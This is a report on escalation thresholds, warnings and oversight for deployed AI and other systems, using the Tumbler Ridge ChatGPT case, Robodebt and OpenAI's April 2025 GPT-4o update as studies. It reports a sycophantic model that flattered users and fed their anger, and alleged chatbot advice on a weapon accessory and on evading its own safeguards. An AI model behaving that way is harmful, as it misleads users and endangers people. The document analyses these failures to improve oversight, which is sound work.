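Older rules in public health and finance set their thresholds in very different ways. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, because one infection can lead to thousands. For less clear-cut events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it is likely to spread abroad and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

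The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms, relies mainly on size. As Gomez and colleagues summarise its thresholds, they include:

- more than 10 per cent of users, or 100,000 clients, affected;
- more than 24 hours' duration;
- two or more member states affected;
- more than 100,000 euros in financial impact.

Small failures are so common in finance that a regulator would not have time to read a report on every one. But DORA makes firms count related incidents with the same root cause together, so a bank cannot avoid reporting a recurring fault by treating each failure as a separate minor incident.

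A deployer needs both kinds of threshold. The benefits agency could require escalation after a single case when a claimant is about to lose her home, and use a count for ordinary mistakes. It should not use DORA's figures, because 10 per cent of its 40,000 claims would be 4,000 wrongful refusals. But grouping incidents by cause would help. Fifteen complaints about misread payslips, spread over six caseworkers, seem unrelated until somebody records their causes and finds that they are the same.

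### A tolerance for the benefits agency

For harms that never stop entirely, Gomez and colleagues recommend setting tolerances, as banks do for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, and its managers escalate when losses rise above a set level.

Suppose the agency launched its software without a proper test, and it wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims. The agency handles about 769 claims a week, so it wrongly refuses about 15 people. That number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of

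√(769 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.9

Two standard deviations above the average is about 23, so the agency might set its threshold at 24. If nothing has changed, chance will produce 24 or more wrongful refusals in about one week in forty, or roughly one false alarm a year. If an update doubled the error rate, the weekly count would average 31 and reach the threshold in about nine weeks in ten.

Nobody at the agency sees the weekly number of wrongful refusals. To count them, caseworkers would have to reread all 154 of a week's refusals, which takes 51 hours. Counting appeals would take much less time. But if only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, the agency normally receives one or two such appeals a week, and two or three in a week with 24 wrongful refusals, a difference nobody would notice. A threshold of five appeals a week would give about as many false alarms as the threshold of 24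 wrongful refusals, but would catch a doubled error rate in only about one week in five.

Adding up the appeals over several months would help if the same share of people kept appealing. But if an update mainly affected people who read little English, wrongful refusals might double while appeals hardly changed. Appeals also arrive weeks after the decision, and some come from people the agency rightly refused.

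A random audit avoids these problems because the agency chooses the files. At the usual error rate, about ten of the 100 refusals in the caseworker's monthly sample will be wrong. If she must escalate when she finds 17 or more errors, she will raise a false alarm about one month in fifty and catch a doubled error rate about two months in three. Reading 100 files every week would catch the doubling much sooner, but would be nearly a full-time job.

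Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Used alone, this trigger would let the agency treat 800 wrongful refusals a year as normal indefinitely, so the agency also needs a ceiling. If its managers had kept to a limit of 1 per cent, the caseworker should find about five wrongful refusals in each sample. An average of ten over several months would break the limit, even if nothing had changed since the launch. The agency should also check whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group.

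### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives this account of the attack.

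OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokesperson said her activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

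OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed it for breaking the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account of hers, which its system for detecting banned users had missed, and reported it to the police.

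This threshold depended heavily on the word "imminent", and in June nobody could truthfully have said that an attack eight months away was imminent. A threshold that requires imminence excludes anyone who plans slowly, even though a slow plan gives other people the most time to intervene. Emergency services need to know how soon an attack may happen so they can decide how fast to respond, but they should be told even if it may be months away.

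O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, method and time. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June account to the police. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

The letter says OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. If so, the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, starting with those its staff had argued about. An organisation that lowers a threshold should reopen the cases that fell just short of the old one. The benefits agency would also need to reopen past cases if it found that its software had been misreading payslips since January.

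In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account. He called an apology "necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

Knowing about the killings makes the June decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. The signal was evidently strong, since a dozen people do not usually debate a trivial case. But to judge the decision fairly, we would also need to know how many similar accounts the reviewers saw that summer, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

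### The lawsuits

Seven families had already sued OpenAI when 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, filed suits in California at the start of September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, and called this inexcusable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month, the province itself sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

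The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Some suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its political relations, blocked the recommendation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the signal was clear enough, but the wrong department decided what to do about it. A department that protects a company's reputation has a reason to avoid telling the police that one of the company's customers may be dangerous, so the final decision should belong to someone whose job is safety.

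OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little compensation. By November there were 41 suits. In another motion that month, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. The free-speech defence seems to fit a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote better than one about what staff did after reading it.

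On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from the material on weapons and explosives. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

The logs also affect how the case should be classified. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because they saw AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as a cause of the attack. But the judge called ChatGPT's responses to the user a central issue. The Canadian Press also describes reports in Mother Jones magazine, based partly on unnamed sources, that the chatbot advised her on a weapon accessory and on how to get round its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, AI may have contributed to the attack, and the case would pass the first of the eight questions. Even if they do not, "discard" means only that countries need not coordinate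 a response, so it gives a company no reason to withhold a warning.

### The therapist's duty to protect

One of the plaintiffs, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. California's Supreme Court considered a therapist's duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's health service that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

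The court held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

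Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor the chatbot is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That seems right about the statute, but it does not settle the moral question. The company, like a therapist, may be the only party that has heard about the plan. It also runs the service, searches the conversations for danger and pays people to read what it finds, so its position differs from that of a stranger who overhears a threat.

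The comparison is weaker on the quality of evidence. A therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. A reviewer at OpenAI has only text, some of it fiction, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. We can't reasonably expect the reviewer to judge as accurately as the therapist, but we can expect them to take a strong suspicion to someone who can find out more.

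Duties to warn can also do harm. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that imposing such a duty on therapists increased homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists stopped asking about violence. States differ in many ways, so the figure is uncertain, but the same could happen with chatbots if escalation drove people with violent thoughts to services that nobody monitors.

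*Tarasoff* also shows the risk of relying on the police. The psychologist escalated within days to people who had the power to detain the patient, but the woman still died.

### False alarms among 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. An automated filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. The filter is right about 99.9 per cent of users, but fewer than one in a thousand of its flags is correct, because there are a million harmless users for every dangerous one.

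If the company passed every flag to the police, officers would visit more than a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. Some would be novelists, and others would be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous. The police would soon start ignoring the company's reports, including the 90 that mattered.

Human review can remove most of the false alarms. In this example, the first reviewers keep 80 per cent of the dangerous users they see and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Specialists then review the remaining users and keep 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

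| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 100 million |
| Automated filter | 90 | About 100,000 |
| First reviewers | 72 | About 1,000 |
| Specialists | 65 | About 50 |

The company would refer about 115 people, more than half of them dangerous. If the first review takes ten minutes a case, all the cases would take about 16,700 hours, or ten full-time jobs, which a company with 100 million users can afford. The many false alarms are therefore a strong argument against referring people automatically, but a weak one against referring anyone at all.

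The result depends heavily on the reviewers. If the first reviewers kept 10 per cent of the harmless users instead of 1 per cent, the company would refer about 565 people, of whom only one in nine would be dangerous. That could easily happen when almost every case is a false alarm and the only mistake people remember is dismissing a dangerous user. Tired reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and start dismissing everyone.

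Reviewers cannot catch the ten dangerous users whom the filter missed, and each further stage misses some more. Reviewers who read the same text as the filter may be misled by the same things, such as a real plan presented as a short story. They cannot tell from a conversation whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. The police or a school might know, which is a reason to involve them in doubtful cases, but asking them means disclosing part of a private conversation.

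### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current escalation path. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The description covers the signal, the threshold and the recipient, but it gives no deadline for any stage and no procedure for resolving a disagreement between a reviewer and a manager, which was apparently the difficulty in June 2025.

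OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI's reviewers could therefore be doing very well, with most of the referrals correct, or they could be sending the police to a great many harmless people, with only five correct.

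OpenAI cited two news reports in support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but an outsider cannot tell without the full conversation. A company that refers somebody should send both sides of the relevant exchange, because a threat can read differently if the chatbot had suggested writing a story that involved one.

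OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing any particular figures. The most useful would be the number of accounts flagged, reviewed and referred, what the police found, and how many of the users the company cleared later hurt someone. The last figure will always be incomplete, because the company learns of such cases only when somebody tells it.

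### A different threshold for each response

As far as published reports show, the staff who debated the June account had two main options: close it, or close it and call the police. Closing it was easy but did nothing about the person, who opened another. Calling the police would have been a serious intrusion if she had turned out to be harmless.

Escalation is less of an all-or-nothing choice when it has several steps. A slightly worrying conversation might lead the chatbot to suggest a crisis line, and a more worrying one might go to a specialist within a day. OpenAI already notifies parents in some cases where a teenager with a linked account shows acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Contacting the police would be the last step, unless an attack seemed close. Each response has its own threshold, which can be lower where a mistake would do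 less harm.

Those thresholds should also take account of who is at risk. Gomez and colleagues point out that a chatbot reply that is harmless to one person can be dangerous to someone who already has psychosis, yet existing severity scales don't adjust for this. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, and they could use this information to decide how quickly a person must read a flagged conversation. The judge wrote that the Tumbler Ridge user had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems. That was a good reason for someone to look again after the account was closed, even though it would not have shown that she was dangerous, since very few such teenagers are.

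## Why warnings are not raised or not heeded

An escalation path helps only if somebody uses it and somebody else responds. Warnings fail in three ways: nobody notices the danger, somebody notices and says nothing, or somebody speaks and a superior overrules or ignores them. An organisation has to know which of these is happening before it can choose a remedy. A confidential hotline doesn't help when nobody has seen the danger, or when staff are already speaking up, as OpenAI staff did when they debated the Tumbler Ridge account.

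### Dangers that build up unnoticed

The sociologist Barry Turner read British accident inquiries for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that disasters seldom arrive without warning. They usually follow an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that don't fit the organisation's beliefs about its dangers accumulate. People miss these events because each person has only part of the information, experts dismiss complaints from outsiders, and work on one problem distracts everyone from another.

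One of Turner's cases was the Welsh village of Aberfan, where in 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 116 children and 28 adults. Residents had complained about the waste for years, but they thought the danger came from one very fine kind. When they got an agreement to stop tipping that kind, they believed the matter was settled. A benefits agency could make a similar mistake if it fixed a slow website and took the drop in complaints as a sign that its decisions were sound.

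People can also notice a problem and gradually stop seeing it as one. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. They analysed the damage and concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and the shuttle flew again. Each later flight that returned safely with damaged rings made the damage look more normal. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, which makes the process harder to detect than recklessness.

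Turner and Vaughan both started from disasters and worked backwards. Many organisations probably have odd events and accepted faults that never lead to disaster, so their work is better at explaining how warnings get lost than at predicting which ones matter. It still gives deployers a reason to compare this month's errors with the tolerance they set before launch, and not only with last month's errors.

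### Why people who notice keep quiet

In a 2000 paper, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees usually stay silent more because of how their organisation is run than because they are timid. Managers dislike negative feedback, and many believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. They therefore keep decisions at the top, give employees few ways to raise criticism, and react badly when they do. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both, and new recruits can quickly learn this without seeing anyone punished.

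Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. The most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation, for example as a troublemaker. The sample is small, but the finding matters because a law against dismissal does little for someone worried about her reputation.

Research on AI developers has reached similar conclusions. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews research in which software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist, but often lacked the power to act on them. Some stayed silent because they needed the money, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or depended on the job for a visa. Strict hierarchies made it hard to speak up, and so did friendly workplaces, where objecting can feel like attacking one's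 friends.

Amy Edmondson came across the effect of silence by accident while studying medication errors in eight hospital units. Investigators collected error data for six months, and staff completed a survey about how well their unit worked. Edmondson expected the better-run units to make fewer errors, but they appeared to make more. She then sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error figures nor the survey results. His ranking of the units by how openly people talked about mistakes closely matched their ranking by detected errors. The most likely explanation is that staff in the better-run units were reporting their errors, while staff in the others were hiding them.

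Edmondson later called the underlying condition psychological safety, a shared belief among team members that they can safely take risks such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. Eight units are too few to settle much, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. But her result suggests that a benefits agency director who compares two offices and praises the one that reports no problems with the software may be praising an office where staff don't feel safe reporting them.

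### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Its software did simple arithmetic, without machine learning. Australian law based a person's benefits on what they earned in each fortnight. But the scheme took annual income from tax records and, unless the person supplied better information, spread it evenly over the period the employer had declared, which was often the whole year. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars between July and December, lost her job, and then claimed benefits until June. Averaged over the whole year, her income would be 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even in the thirteen fortnights when she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and she would receive a demand for money she did not owe.

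The Human Services department paid the benefits and devised the scheme, while the Social Services department was responsible for the policy and the law. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and an official there called the method "flawed" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Human Services found in its own analysis that year that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

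In January 2015 a manager at Social Services strongly advised against the proposal. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief to ministers. The version that the minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February still said the law would have to change. Less than two weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and that officials would assess income the same way as before. The claim about assessing income was false, as the Royal Commission explains in the overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

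The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. This helps to explain why Social Services stopped objecting, since it had some reason to think its warning had been heeded.

Evidence against the scheme grew once it was running. In a pilot in mid-2015, about 60 per cent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November email, it was not going to her. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began complaining in early 2016. She wrote that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act", and took her concerns to her supervisor, a help desk, her director and eventually Campbell. The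 Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them.

By then newspapers were reporting many cases of people with wrong debts, and in January 2017 an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging, which Human Services had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped the request because she feared that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. The anti-corruption body later concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

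Some of the department's lawyers had doubts too. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that a deputy general counsel told the inquiry he had raised concerns that year. Riotact, a Canberra news site, reports that a former principal legal officer described a culture in which "no one wanted to give [Campbell] bad news".

Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no legislation or cases. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had intentionally misled him. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules matched the law, and for the next two years ministers quoted his report to critics.

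Tribunal members who ruled against averaging had little effect either, because nobody published their decisions and Human Services went on averaging. In August 2018 a private law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or asked the firm to finalise it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised against it and two people went to court. It repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled another 1.75 billion in debts.

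Robodebt contains all three failures, but the third caused most of the harm. People noticed the legal problem before the scheme began and said so in writing, but their warnings then disappeared from the documents that others relied on. Cabinet relied on the proposal, the Ombudsman on the department's explanation, and ministers on the Ombudsman, so three seemingly separate assurances all came from the two departments running the scheme.

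The two inquiries disagree about whether Morrison should have caught the contradiction. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why a change in the law was no longer necessary. The anti-corruption body cleared him of corrupt conduct, noting that this was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio and that, if he had asked, his department would probably have reassured him because its own staff had been misled. Both points can be right. A busy minister ought to ask, but asking is much more useful if the department has to attach the legal opinion to its answer.

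The anti-corruption body found that only two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred neither for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. It agreed there had been serious maladministration, and blamed much of what happened in 2015 on a rushed timetable, ignorance of the law and pressure from a senior manager. An organisation that screened out dishonest staff would still have had those problems.

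### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

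OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Before release, the model did well on most of the automated tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each model thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody specifically reported. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, but the release process included no test for it.

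Managers had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few people had a bad feeling about it. They released it, which OpenAI now says was the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting test results ahead of its testers' concerns (Willison, 2025). He is right about this release, but always siding with the testers would be a poor rule. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. If that happens with every update, managers had some excuse for discounting the testers' unease.

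The better criticism is that managers relied on A/B tests that could not show that the testers were wrong, since users would probably also like a model that had started to flatter them. Managers could also have chosen something between releasing and cancelling, such as asking the testers to spend two more days finding examples of whatever felt off. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release based on qualitative judgements of a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good, and that it will sometimes try models on volunteers first.

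### Reporting without blame

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their own company, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that would identify the person and publish the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

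The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976, so people in aviation evidently trust it. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. American flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

A hospital or a benefits agency could copy the main features by sending reports to someone outside the line of management and promising not to discipline people for honest mistakes they report promptly. The promise should not protect an official who deliberately misleads an Ombudsman, even if the official later reports it. No-blame reporting works best when the reporter has made or seen a mistake, so it would have done little for Taylor, who was objecting to the policy itself.

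### Written answers and a way round the manager

Taylor needed somebody to answer her. A duty to reply in writing makes it harder to ignore a concern, because the person replying must either act or sign a reason for not acting. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended such a rule for draft legal advice, under which a department should have the advice finalised within three months of receiving it or record why not. Under that rule, someone would have had to document a decision on the law firm's draft by November 2018, a year before the government gave up averaging. The government had implemented most of the recommendations on legal advice by February 2026, but it is too soon to know whether they work.

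Since 1971, the US State Department's Dissent Channel has let diplomats send objections to the department's policy planners, who must normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Dissenters seldom change the policy. A written reply can easily become a polite form letter, so any rule requiring a reply should at least require it to address the evidence the employee gave.

A reporting channel that bypasses the line manager helps when the manager is the problem. The best evidence comes from the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed internal reporting records from about a thousand American public companies. Companies whose employees used these systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. This doesn't prove that the systems caused the difference, because well-run companies may have both more reports and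 fewer scandals. But it is evidence against the common assumption that many reports are a bad sign.

The route for raising warnings has to lead to someone who does not own the project. Taylor got past her manager and reached the top of the department, but the department was publicly defending the scheme at the time. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who cannot get the head of claims to act should be able to go to an internal auditor, who loses nothing if the software turns out to be faulty.

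### Legal protection

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They may go straight to a public authority. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a worker is treated badly after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason.

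Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. When the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, it said this protection would apply from 2 August 2026. But the Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. An employee who reports before then that her agency has done no impact assessment is not reporting a breach of the Act, though she may be able to rely on data protection law or another law that the directive covers.

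California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers far fewer people. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. They may report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. SB 53 would not protect a caseworker at a benefits agency or a tester who thought a chatbot's tone was off. Both would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal.

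The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect people who report that developing, deploying or using AI endangers public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. Someone who lost their job for reporting could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and nobody could sign these rights away in an employment contract. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

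Laws protecting whistleblowers have had modest success. A 2010 paper by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 large American corporate frauds. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Money seems to encourage people more than protection does, but a reward tied to recovered funds works poorly for harms like wrongful refusals, which save the government money.

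Australia has its own gaps. The findings on Robodebt brought new calls there to protect whistleblowers, according to The Point (2026).

### When most warnings are wrong

Managers who ignore warnings have often seen earlier warnings prove wrong. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at an American army base, health officials warned of a pandemic like that of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was linked to about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

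Constant alarms also wear people out. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of computerised drug safety warnings. Many of those warnings were trivial, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. Similarly, an organisation that treats every employee's worry as an emergency could end up dismissing serious ones.

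A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth investigating. Suppose one warning in ten is right, a week's delay to investigate costs 50,000 dollars, and launching with a real fault would do 2 million dollars of harm. If the investigation would reliably find the fault, it prevents 200,000 dollars of harm on average, four times what it costs. If only one warning in a hundred is right, the average falls to 20,000 dollars, less than the cost of the delay, and the organisation should launch without investigating. Managers who say that most warnings are wrong should therefore know roughly what share are wrong, which requires keeping count.

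### Telling a good overruling from a bad one

When judging a decision to overrule a warning, it is more useful to ask whether the evidence against the warning would have looked different if the warning had been right than to look at the outcome. A reasonable decision can still turn out badly, and nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, partly because the boosters' sealing rings had also been damaged on warm days, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. The discussion concentrated on flights with damage. When the presidential commission looked at all the flights, it found ring damage on all four earlier launches at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Three statisticians later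 used the data available that night to estimate at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure at the launch temperature of 31°F. The engineers had not proved their case, but the managers had no evidence from launches that cold, and a few hours spent analysing the complete record would have strengthened the warning considerably.

A normal audit result is a reason to dismiss a warning only if the result would have looked different had the warning been right. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency says that the software has started refusing people who have several employers. There are 2,000 such claims a year, and she thinks the software now wrongly refuses 8 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of other claims. The head of claims replies that the monthly audit looks normal. But that audit checks 100 refusals, and it should find about five mistakes if she is wrong and six or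 seven if she is right. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the audit is no reason to overrule her.

Fifty refusals from that group would be a much better test. If about a fifth of the group's claims are normally refused, about fifteen of the 50 should be mistakes if the caseworker is right, and two or three if she is wrong. Reading them takes about 17 hours and costs 750 dollars. If the head of claims runs this test, finds two mistakes and leaves the software running, her decision to overrule the caseworker is sound, even if some other fault appears in the spring.

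The head of claims should also write down what would change her mind. During the swine flu debate, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what new information would lead officials to reconsider vaccinating everyone. They never gave a proper answer, and the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later recommended "Alexander's question" to anyone deciding under uncertainty. For the head of claims, the answer might be seven mistakes in the next 50 files. The caseworker then knows what to look for and does not have to restart the argument.

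## Who can stop a system, and whether they do in time

If the head of claims reads the 50 files and finds 15 mistakes, she knows that the software is wrongly refusing claims from people with several employers. It will keep doing so until somebody intervenes. There are five main ways to intervene in an AI system, which can be ranked from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Intervention | At the benefits agency | Who can order it | Cost if it proves unnecessary |
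|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | A caseworker retypes a pay figure that the software misread | Any caseworker | A few minutes |
| Override a decision | A caseworker approves a claim that the software refused | Duty caseworker | Time to read the file, and perhaps a wrong payment |
| Restrict use | The software stops deciding claims from people with several employers | Head of claims | Slower decisions for that group |
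| Roll back | The agency returns to last month's version | Systems manager | Loss of whatever the update improved |
| Switch off | Caseworkers decide every claim | Head of claims or director | Long delays for most claimants |

The two mildest interventions leave the fault in place. A caseworker who corrects the same kind of misread payslip ten times in a week has helped ten people, but she also has evidence that someone should restrict the software or roll it back.

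Every intervention on the ladder needs the same six things:

- authority to act without waiting for someone who is hard to reach;
- information that something is wrong;
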